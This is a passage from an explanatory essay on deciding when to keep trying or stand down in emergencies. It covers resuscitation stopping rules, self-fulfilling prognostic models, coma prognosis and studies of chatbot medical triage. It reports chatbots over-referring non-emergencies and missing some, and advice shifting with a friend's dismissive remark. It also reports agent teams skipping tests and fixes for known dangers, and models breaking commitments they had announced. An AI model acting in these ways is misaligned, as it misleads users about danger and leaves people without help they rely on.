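Interviews with 31 ambulance clinicians and 14 bereaved relatives help explain this choice. Clinicians often felt confident that a patient would die or be left with a very poor quality of life, but thought the old guidance required them to continue. Some carried on because the patient was young, even when everything else pointed to a poor outcome. Relatives needed to know that everything possible had been done, though some were distressed by how long the resuscitation took. They could also tell the crew what the patient would have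 wanted, which the basic life support rule does not take into account.

A guideline that relies on judgment can use this information, but its error rate is harder to measure because two crews may weigh the same factors differently. Researchers can test a checklist by applying it to old records and counting the survivors who met its criteria for stopping treatment.

### Predictions that make themselves true

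A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that a model can keep predicting well while the treatment policy based on it harms patients.

Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to restrict it to the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour has been growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the hospital now withholds the treatment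 from the only patients it helps.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these invented results:

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat slow-growing tumours only | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the AUC rises because the patients predicted to do badly now do even worse.

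The hospital chose patients by q1 when it should have used the effect of treatment, which is zero for slow-growing tumours and 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones.

A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients, and a rise does not always mean harm. Suppose doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and give them an effective drug. The drug prevents some of the predicted heart attacks, so the model looks less accurate. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model even though it was saving lives.

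van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider calibration. In the example, the model forecast that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did once treatment stopped, so a calibration check would detect the change. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment did not change, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions.

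A stopping rule is meant to spare patients a burden without changing whether they live, so unchanged survival would be a success. But a change is hard to detect. If a model forecasts 1% survival and doctors stop treatment, survival will be about 0%, and it would take hundreds of patients to tell those two rates apart.

The proofs cover a simple case, in which a single yes-or-no feature guides treatment and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They show that the harm is possible, but not how common it is. Accuracy alone, even when measured on many patients, can't show whether a real model causes this harm. To check, the paper recommends a cluster randomized trial, which randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

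### Waiting, and requiring a second sign

Self-fulfilling prophecies are a particular danger when a patient has been resuscitated but is still in a coma. Most of the later deaths follow a decision to withdraw treatment because doctors expect a poor neurological outcome, according to the *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines contain several safeguards against deciding too soon.

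The first is that doctors should wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before drawing any conclusion about the brain's recovery. Kortli and Nasa (2026), in *The neurological phoenix*, explain that the processes injuring the brain continue for 48 to 72 hours. Early tests can also mislead. Pupils that don't react to light are a poor guide in the first hours but much better after several days, and almost flat brain activity on the first day is fairly common in patients who later recover. Sedatives can produce similar results, so doctors must first rule out their lingering effects.

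The second safeguard is to require agreement. If the patient is still unconscious at 72 hours, a poor outcome is likely only when at least two of these signs are present:

- neither the pupils nor the corneas respond when tested
- the brain's surface shows no response to electrical stimulation of a nerve in either arm
- an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, shows a "highly malignant" pattern after the first 24 hours
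- the blood contains a high level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that injured nerve cells release
- continuous, widespread muscle jerks occurred within the first 72 hours
- a brain scan shows extensive damage from lack of oxygen.

Requiring two signs helps a lot if each one is reliable. If each of the six wrongly appeared in 1% of patients who would recover well, and the errors were independent, at least two would appear together in only about 0.15% of those patients. But when hospitals in one large trial read their own EEGs, the malignant patterns wrongly appeared in 7% of patients who went on to do well. If all six signs were that unreliable, at least two would appear together in about 6% of such patients, which is hardly better than relying on one sign. The errors may not be independent either, since a sedative can affect the EEG and the reflexes at once.

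*Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* reports that validation studies in Europe and Asia have found almost no false positives for the two-sign rule. However, withdrawing treatment could hide some errors. Nolan and colleagues point out that doctors cannot conceal the results of a bedside examination from the treating team. If the team sees unreactive pupils and withdraws treatment, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction.

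The third safeguard is a verdict of "indeterminate". Doctors do not predict a poor outcome for a patient with fewer than two of the signs. Unless other tests suggest a good recovery, they keep observing the patient and test again later. In validation studies, almost half of the patients assessed had an indeterminate prognosis, and some of them had recovered well six months later.

The verdict is common partly because many patients who will do badly lack any given sign. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* reports that about 20% of them have absent pupil and corneal reflexes. The share with a highly malignant EEG falls from roughly 50% at 12 hours to 20% at 36 hours. Waiting makes some signs more reliable, but others disappear. It also means more days of intensive care for patients who will not recover. The guidelines accept these extra days because they treat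 a falsely pessimistic prediction as the more serious error.

Even a confident prediction is not enough to decide whether to withdraw treatment. Under the guidelines, doctors should discuss this decision separately, considering the patient's age, other illnesses, general organ function and preferences. Resuscitation Council UK gives the same advice and has the same 72-hour and two-sign requirements.

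An ambulance crew cannot use most of these safeguards because a patient without a heartbeat cannot wait three days for a clearer answer, whereas intensive care can keep a patient alive while doctors gather more evidence.

### An AI tool that predicts what doctors would do

In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool for decisions about continuing or withdrawing life support. They recruited 36 intensive care specialists and trainees from two Amsterdam hospitals and showed each of them 25 hypothetical patients. For each patient, the doctors chose whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

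The researchers fitted a statistical model to these choices, using twelve features of each case. A doctor enters a patient's details, and the tool estimates what percentage of colleagues would choose each option. It uses colour to show which details push towards continuing or withdrawing treatment. Age and the patient's or family's values were among the strongest influences. The expected length of further intensive care had no clear effect, although doctors had suggested including it.

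The tool could help a team see why its members disagree. If one doctor gives more weight to frailty and another to the family's account of what the patient would accept, they can discuss that openly. The one-week trial also lets them delay the decision. Thoral and colleagues found that doctors tended to choose the trial when the prognosis was uncertain.

But the tool relies on doctors to predict whether a patient will recover. They have to enter the heart, lung, kidney and brain impairment they expect after intensive care. If their forecast is too pessimistic, the tool will show how many colleagues would withdraw treatment based on it, and their agreement may make the mistake look well founded.

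The researchers warn that the tool may reinforce majority opinion. Partly for this reason, they show percentages instead of a recommendation, and they want to compare the model with the views of the public and patients' groups. They have not yet shown that using the tool improves decisions for real patients. In their example, only 9% of doctors would continue treatment. A worried family could easily mistake that for a 9% chance of survival, though no patient's outcome went into the model.

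## How should an assistant choose between acting, handing off and standing down?

The rule for deciding whether a burdensome treatment is worth trying also works for an assistant, with the effect of acting, q1 − q0, as the chance of making the difference. If V is the value of the good outcome compared with the bad one, and c the cost of acting, then acting is better than doing nothing when:

(q1 − q0) × V > c

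Suppose V is 100 and c is 2, so acting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. If q0 is 0.02 and q1 is 0.03, acting raises it by only 1 point and is not worthwhile. Over a hundred such attempts, c would total 200, and the attempts would produce, on average, one extra good outcome worth 100.

### What acting costs

The greatest harm from intervening is often delay, as when someone reads an assistant's long reply before phoning for an ambulance. Intervening can also distract. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz describes LookOut, an early assistant that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. He treats an unwanted offer as more harmful the more the user is concentrating on something else. By that reasoning, interrupting a nurse who is measuring out a drug would be especially harmful.

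False hope can lead a family to put off saying goodbye. Contacting a suicidal user's relatives reveals something the user may have told nobody else, and a user who learns that an assistant does this may tell it less next time. Intervening can also harm third parties. An ambulance sent to one address is unavailable elsewhere, and an agent that restarts a shared server to save one job may interrupt everyone else's.

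Some of these effects also change q1. If a delay lowers the patient's own chance of survival, that reduction belongs in q1. Counting it again in c would make acting look worse than it is.

### The value of a hand-off

An assistant that can do almost nothing itself may still know who can. Let r be the chance that it reaches the recipient and the recipient takes over, and q2 the recipient's chance of success. If nobody takes over, the chance of a good outcome stays at q0. The overall chance is then:

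r × q2 + (1 − r) × q0

In the example above, let r be 0.6 and q2 be 0.5. The chance of a good outcome is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.308, up from 0.02. The hand-off gains 28.8, compared with 1 for acting. Even if the hand-off also has a downside of 2, it is still the better choice.

For a crisis line, r is the chance that the user makes contact multiplied by the chance that somebody answers. Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026), a report card on the US suicide and crisis line, shows that the in-state answer rate rose from 68% in July 2022 to 93% in June 2026. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the line's answer rates rose for calls but fluctuated for texts and chats, so r may depend on how the user makes contact. If 30% of users called when an assistant recommended it, and the line answered 93% of those calls, r would be only 28%. When a user declines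 to call, r is close to zero however well staffed the line is.

In the example, the hand-off gains 48 × r, so at a cost of 2 it is worth trying whenever r is above about 4%. An unanswered hand-off does more damage when the assistant could have helped and stopped trying. Suppose the assistant's own chance of success is 40% instead of 3%, so that acting alone gains 38. The gains before costs are then:

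| Chance that the recipient takes over (r) | Hand off and stop | Hand off, then act if nobody takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 44.6 | 47.3 |
| 60% | 28.8 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| 0% | 0 | 38.0 |

Handing off and stopping beats acting alone only when r is above 79%. Following up after the hand-off is better than stopping whenever r is below 100%, provided the assistant soon finds out that nobody has taken over. Where minutes matter, it should act while it waits. An assistant that treats a sent message as a completed hand-off is assuming that r is 100%. If r is really 30%, it expects to gain 48 but gains 14.4 on average.

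### Checking before giving up

So far the probabilities have been known. In practice, an assistant often suspects that it cannot help without being sure. Let p be the chance that this is a case where acting would help, B the net benefit of acting if it is, and H the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × B > (1 − p) × H, or:

p > H / (H + B)

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives example harm scores for a disease: 95 if doctors miss it, 15 if they treat it, 5 if they intervene on a healthy person and 0 if they leave a healthy person alone. Intervening reduces the harm by 80 if the person is sick and adds 5 if the person is healthy, so doctors should intervene when the chance of disease is above 5/85, or about 6%. A doctor who is 90% sure that a patient is healthy should therefore still intervene. Likewise, an assistant that is 90%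 sure it cannot help should keep trying if missing a chance to help is that much worse than a needless attempt.

The assistant may also be able to find out more before it chooses. Suppose acting has a 5% chance of adding 40 points of value and otherwise adds nothing, but uses up 5 points either way. A quick check uses up 0.5 points and shows whether acting would help.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.05 × 40 − 5 = −3.
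- Standing down is worth 0.
- Checking, then acting only if it would help, is worth 0.05 × (40 − 5) − 0.5 = 1.25.

The check is worth 1.75 before subtracting its drawbacks, and the assistant should skip it if those drawbacks exceed that amount. Decision theorists call this 1.75 the value of information. Even if the check caught only 80% of the cases where acting would help and gave a false alarm in 10% of the others, checking first would still be worth about 0.4.

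With the perfect check, the assistant should stand down without checking if p is below 1.4%, check if p is between 1.4% and 90%, and act immediately if p is higher. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two similar thresholds for doctors, one between withholding treatment and testing, and the other between testing and treating. Horvitz derived such thresholds for assistants. His LookOut system did nothing when the user was unlikely to want to schedule a meeting, asked when the chance was moderate, and opened the calendar when the chance was high. LookOut was uncertain about what the user wanted rather than whether acting would work, but the calculation has the same form.

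A check is useful only if some result would change the decision, and it should be easy to undo. An agent can search backups for a missing record without changing anything, but attempting a repair may overwrite data that a specialist could have recovered. Asking a user one question is usually safe too, though in a cardiac arrest even that has to take seconds, because the delay can lower the chance of survival.

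Standing down can be hard to undo. An assistant that makes one attempt too many can still stop afterwards, but a family wrongly told that nothing can be done may not ask anyone else. The assistant therefore has reason to check before saying that a case is hopeless, even when it no longer expects to succeed.

### When other people could help

Suppose several people could each solve a problem, and each independently succeeds with chance p. The nth helper makes a difference only if the first n − 1 all fail, so that helper adds:

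p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

If p is 0.5, the first helper adds 50 percentage points, the second 25 and the fifth about 3. If V is 100 and each helper has a cost of 2, the fifth is just worth having, but the sixth is not because it adds only 1.6 points.

This holds only if the first n − 1 people really try. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One participant, actually a recorded voice, seemed to have a seizure, choking and begging for help. The students could not find out what anyone else was doing.

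Eighty-five percent of participants who thought they were the only listener reported the seizure before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

From these figures, the chance that at least one person in a group would report the seizure in time is 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is each person's chance of doing so. It comes to 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five. Four extra people added nothing, and they made help slower. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about a 50% chance of having reported the seizure, while the chance for a group of five was zero. (The groups were small, with 13 students in the smallest.)

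A bystander who judges her help redundant can be badly wrong about q0. If one of five bystanders assumes that each of the others will respond as reliably as a person alone, she would put the chance that all four fail to report the seizure at about 1 in 2,000. At the response rate the experiment found in groups, the chance was 23%. Darley and Latané suggest that people may reason this way, but their results do not show that the students did. The students said the presence of others had made no difference to them, and those who never responded seemed undecided and upset.

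Economists study a similar problem called the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone loses unless one person bears a cost. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) links it to Darley and Latané's findings. In theory, a larger group makes each member less likely to volunteer and makes it less likely that anyone will. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second.

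Evidence from real streets is also more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%.

Unlike the students, these bystanders could usually see one another. The researchers also counted a calming gesture as an intervention, and they did not measure whether the interventions worked. Their figure is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that somebody will do something about a street fight, but it does not show that a particular victim has the help they need.

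An assistant should distinguish people who might help from people who are helping. If a user describes a collapsed stranger on a crowded platform, the crowd is weak evidence that anyone has called an ambulance. The assistant can tell the user to ask aloud who has called, and to call immediately if nobody answers.

### When the other helpers are copies

Suppose twenty people on that platform all consult the same assistant. If every copy concludes that somebody else must have called, nobody calls, but if every copy recommends calling, the dispatcher gets twenty calls about one patient.

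*Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes a version of this problem. A trillionaire offers a billion dollars to one of twenty rational thinkers, who may not confer, but pays only if exactly one sends a telegram. If they all reason identically to a definite answer, either nobody sends a telegram or everybody does. Their best plan is for each to send one with probability 1/20, which gives a 38% chance that exactly one arrives.

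In an emergency, too many helpers are usually better than none. Suppose any one call secures an outcome worth 100 and each call costs 2. If each of the twenty copies recommended calling with probability a, and every user obeyed, the expected value would be:

100 × (1 − (1 − a)^20) − 40 × a

This is highest when a is about 19%. On average 3.7 people would then call, and there would still be a 1.6% chance that nobody did. The plan is worth about 91, compared with 60 if everyone calls and 98 if one person has the job of calling.

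Copies cannot easily carry out such a plan unaided. As *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains, agents that share the same decision rule and see the same things will have the same probabilities of choosing each action, so something else has to make their choices differ. Language models pick their words partly at random, but in *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) found that none of six models reliably chose between two options with the probabilities he specified. Showing the models their previous choices did not solve the problem, though giving them a random number generator helped a great deal.

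Models may not use a source of randomness unless somebody tells them how. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), agents had a goal and a die that they could roll or ignore. When an agent was stuck and could escape only by temporarily making its position worse, Claude Opus 5.5 used the die to escape in 21 of 96 trials. The other three models almost never did.

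Similar reasoning can also lead every agent to make the same choice. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to draw on a limited resource. Groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random in proportion to the capacity would be expected to overload it in 26% to 31% of rounds in the two set-ups for which the paper gives this rate. The experiments did not fully control for other differences between the larger and smaller models. Overloading matters for hand-offs because a value of r measured when a few assistants refer people to a helpline may be too high once millions do.

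The formula for extra helpers is also less reliable for copies of the same model, because it assumes that helpers fail independently. If the first copy fails because it doesn't know something, the next nineteen probably don't know it either. Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the questions may have appeared in the models' training data. A second model's agreement that a case is hopeless is therefore weaker confirmation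 than an independent opinion would be.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, observed something like the bystander effect among copies of a model working together. They asked for a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. Sometimes a single agent wrote it, and sometimes a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

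With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of agents than for programs built by agents working alone. The teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to try to fix a danger they had found. Across the models tested, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps between teams and lone agents less well.

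The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The study covered only Claude models, but its result is consistent with the train platform calculation, where giving one person the job beat every plan based on chance.

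The agent with the job should also confirm that it has accepted. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, put nine models in games where each player publicly announced an action and then privately chose one. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers had assigned the announcements, and the games often rewarded breaking them, so cooperative agents may be more dependable. Even so, another agent's statement that it will handle a problem should raise r, but not to 1, and evidence that the agent has started work should raise r further.

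### Duties to rescue and to stay

Many people will feel that this arithmetic is the wrong way to think about someone in danger. A lifeguard owes a drowning swimmer an attempt, and she misunderstands her job if she first weighs his 1% chance against the effort required. A doctor with no treatment left to offer a dying patient should still visit him. These duties come from the relationship between two people. The rule above treats each person as a source of expected value, so enough small burdens on others could outweigh someone's only chance.

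One reply is to add the missing considerations to the sum, either by giving a separate value to keeping someone company or by raising V for people who rely on the assistant. This changes some of the answers but doesn't answer the objection, because a larger number can still outweigh any consideration in the sum. If staying with a frightened user is worth 3 and another task is worth 4, the assistant will still leave the user to do the other task.

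A better reply is to make certain duties mandatory instead of weighing them in the calculation. Developers can require an assistant to say plainly when it has stopped trying, to attempt a hand-off whenever someone else might be able to help, and to continue responding to a person in danger who wants to keep talking. The assistant then uses the calculation to choose among the options that meet these requirements.

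Even then, the duties depend partly on the calculation. People usually understand a duty to rescue as a duty to help when the burden of doing so is reasonable, so nobody can apply it without some idea of q1 − q0 and c. The duty to rescue does not require a passer-by to push an ambulance crew aside and take over the chest compressions, and the duty not to abandon someone does not require treatment that cannot work.

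A duty can also arise from what the assistant has already done. Most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger, but a person who begins a rescue and leaves the victim worse off may be legally liable. An assistant that has talked to a suicidal user for an hour may have a similar moral responsibility, because the user might otherwise have called a friend. If the assistant then goes silent, q0 may be lower than it was before the conversation began.

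This reply does not settle which downsides can excuse an assistant from trying. In the first example, acting had a benefit of 1 and a downside of 2. Most people would excuse a rescuer who held back because of serious danger to herself, but an assistant faces no such danger, and the price of a few more minutes of computing is a poor reason to deny someone a 1% chance of living. The case for standing down is much stronger if acting would cause the patient pain or take an ambulance that somebody else needs.

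## What can an assistant do in a medical emergency?

In a medical emergency, someone has to recognize the danger, call for help, keep the patient alive until an ambulance arrives, and then make way for the crew. An assistant can help most at the start, when a user who is unsure whether to call may have nobody else to ask.

### Recognizing the emergency

Cardiac arrest is an easy case. If a woman types that her father has collapsed and isn't breathing, she needs a one-line reply telling her to call an ambulance now. If she would have called anyway, the assistant has only delayed her. Recognizing the danger is more useful when an illness still looks mild but is getting worse.

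*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's consumer health tool judges how urgently a patient needs care. The test took place within days of the tool's launch in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood tests. Three physicians set the correct urgency for each, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The study also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of transport, and whether somebody had offered an opinion on the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses.

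Half of the 60 vignettes had a single correct answer. For these vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged people who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by suggesting a doctor's appointment, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 52% comes from only two illnesses. Asthma attacks account for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool missed none of 128.

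The assistant's explanations show that it often noticed the danger. In the asthma case, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but discounted this sign partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". This is a recognition-action gap, in which a system correctly identifies the problem but does not take the right action. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would score such a response 2 out of 5.

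Other people's opinions also affected the tool's recommendations. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed 13% of the time when the message included a remark such as a friend's view that the symptoms weren't serious, and 3% of the time when it didn't. A user who consults an assistant because her family is playing down her symptoms needs a judgment that doesn't depend on theirs.

The researchers separately checked when a "Help is available" banner, linking to the 988 crisis line, appeared for patients with suicidal thoughts. It appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. One patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared all 16 times when he described only his symptoms, but never when the message also included normal test results, which were irrelevant to the danger he was in.

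### OpenAI's reply and the re-tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In a fuller reply reported by Medical Economics, the company said that people use the product over several messages and can answer its follow-up questions. The researchers required a single choice from four levels. They acknowledge this limitation but expect real users to do no better, because people leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice.

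In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on six other models. On the four vignettes behind the 52% figure, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in patients' language and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with one letter.

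Every free-text "miss" was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the actual advice was typically to be seen that day. For ketoacidosis, the replies also included advice to check glucose and ketones, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. A doctor who reviewed two of these replies judged them safe.

OpenAI's objection is therefore partly right, and 52% is a poor estimate of how often the product fails real patients. But advice that depends on a home test helps only if the patient does the test and acts on the result, and neither study followed the conversation that far. Most responses to the symptoms-only asthma case were also scored as under-triage in every format, although the reviewing doctor doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer.

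Newer models seem to err in the other direction. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies in the same material but sent 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies to hospital. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% and sent about 10%. When the researchers asked each model how likely an emergency was, all of them ranked the cases well. The researchers conclude that much of the difference comes from how readily a model acts on its estimate.

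Instructions can change how readily a model refers people to emergency care. When told that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more of the emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Claude models shifted less than instructed. All these detection rates come from variants of the same four vignettes, so a model that handles the asthma cases well will score well.

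Psychiatric cases show a similar lean towards caution. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) report that the chatbots rated 5.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, while 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases where they missed an emergency, so seeking a second opinion only when confidence was low would have caught none of these errors.

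An assistant's effect also depends on what the user would have consulted instead. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's urgent-care advice service. Both chatbots recommended hospital for all five emergencies. The symptom checker missed one, an acute glaucoma, and recommended a call with a nurse. Both chatbots rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was, while the checker classified it correctly. Five emergencies are too few to rank the three tools.

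### What HealthBench measures

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, tests whether an assistant misses emergencies and whether it urges emergency care when none is needed. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading each reply. The emergency-referral conversations include emergencies, non-emergencies, and conditional cases, where the right advice depends on a missing fact. In a conditional case, a good reply asks for the fact or explains when to seek immediate care.

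On the benchmark's urgent cases, OpenAI reported an error rate of 20.6% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, ran newer models on 453 of the emergency-referral conversations in September 2026:

| Model | Emergencies recognized | Conditional cases sent straight to emergency care | Non-emergencies sent to emergency care |
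|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.1% | 35.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.4% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Jev | 95.7% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 15.0% | 0.7% |

Jev is a specialized model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options. The models only had to classify each conversation, with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum, so these results are not official HealthBench scores. They also don't show whether a frightened user would find the instruction at the top of the reply or several paragraphs down.

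HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), tests tasks that clinicians bring to a model, so it is less relevant to a member of the public deciding whether to call an ambulance. For ordinary users, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians compared 3,500 responses and found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or referrals less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who had unlimited time to write their answers.

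### What over-triage costs

Most people who describe a symptom to a chatbot are not having an emergency, so even a low false-alarm rate can send many people to hospital unnecessarily. Suppose 10,000 people, most of them without an emergency, consult an assistant that recognizes 97% of emergencies and wrongly sends 12% of everyone else to hospital. That is the lowest false-alarm rate that Yamin and colleagues report for the newer models, and it would still mean more than 600 unnecessary hospital visits.

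| Share who have an emergency | Emergencies caught | People sent needlessly | Share of those sent who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 970 | 1,080 | 47% |
| 1% | 97 | 1,188 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 1,199 | 0.8% |

The assistant is equally accurate in all three rows. At a 1% base rate, it sends about 12 people to emergency care needlessly for every emergency it catches. In the main test set that Yamin and colleagues used, 11% of cases were emergencies, so the same behaviour looks far less wasteful there than it would among ordinary users. But the vignettes may exaggerate the false-alarm rate, since many of the non-emergencies still needed a doctor within a day or two. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's on clear non-emergencies, the assistant would send 198 people needlessly at the same base rate, or about two for every emergency caught.

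A missed emergency can be fatal. Suppose 60 of the 97 people would have gone to hospital anyway, so the assistant changes what happens to the other 37. If one in ten of those 37 would have died at home but survives in hospital, the advice saves 3.7 lives and leads to 1,188 needless visits, or about 320 per life saved. Most people would accept an unnecessary evening in a waiting room given that ratio.

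An emergency department full of people who don't need it is slower to treat those who do, and some users sent there needlessly will ignore the next warning. According to OpenAI, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If one in a thousand of them made a needless trip to hospital because of its advice, that would be more than 230,000 trips a week.

The rule for choosing under uncertainty also gives a threshold for emergency referrals. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the assistant should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 1%. Yamin and colleagues suggest that hospitals choose the ratio and set each model's threshold using cases they have reviewed, because the models' stated probabilities are mostly poorly calibrated.

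Asking a question first can reduce both errors. Suppose one question ruled out three-quarters of the false alarms in the middle row and wrongly reassured two of the 97 people with emergencies. The assistant would then send 297 people on needless visits and catch 95 emergencies, about three needless visits for each emergency caught.

You et al. found that models rarely ask for more information. On another benchmark, CARE-Bench, there were 37 points where the model needed more information before recommending care. GPT-5.6 Sol asked at ten of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at none. When the researchers asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it flagged a lack of information at 36 of the 37 points, but also at 54 of the 98 points where it had enough.

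### Getting help on the way

When an assistant recognizes an emergency, it can usually help most by getting the user to call emergency services. It generally can't call them itself. A former dispatcher writing for Police1, a news site for police, explains that general chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot call or text 911 or silently alert the local call centre. There is no public sign that any major chatbot had gained any of these abilities by December 2026.

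A chat service that calls 911 itself faces practical obstacles. It often doesn't have the user's address, it must reach the right call centre among many local ones, and the dispatcher needs a number to ring back. Automatic calls could also send ambulances in response to needless referrals like those in the table. The former dispatcher favours a button that lets the user call with one tap, or a connection to a human counsellor who decides whether to involve 911.

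ChatGPT can now contact a trusted person the user has named in advance, but *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that someone in crisis may struggle to set up the feature. A relative in another city can't do chest compressions, but she may be able to give a dispatcher the user's address.

Emergency services have also begun using AI. CBN News' *Major US City Becomes First in Country to Hand 911 Calls Over* (2026) reports that New Orleans was the first American city to send 911 callers to an AI bot. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, and EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that experts want it suspended until a public evaluation is complete. A 2019 memo had warned of bias related to callers' accents, disabilities and race. These systems handle calls that people have already made, so they don't help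 a user who is still typing to an assistant.

A chatbot's advice to call an ambulance only helps if someone makes the call. The assistant should give that advice first, keep it short, and ask whether anyone is on the phone with emergency services.

### Until the crew takes over

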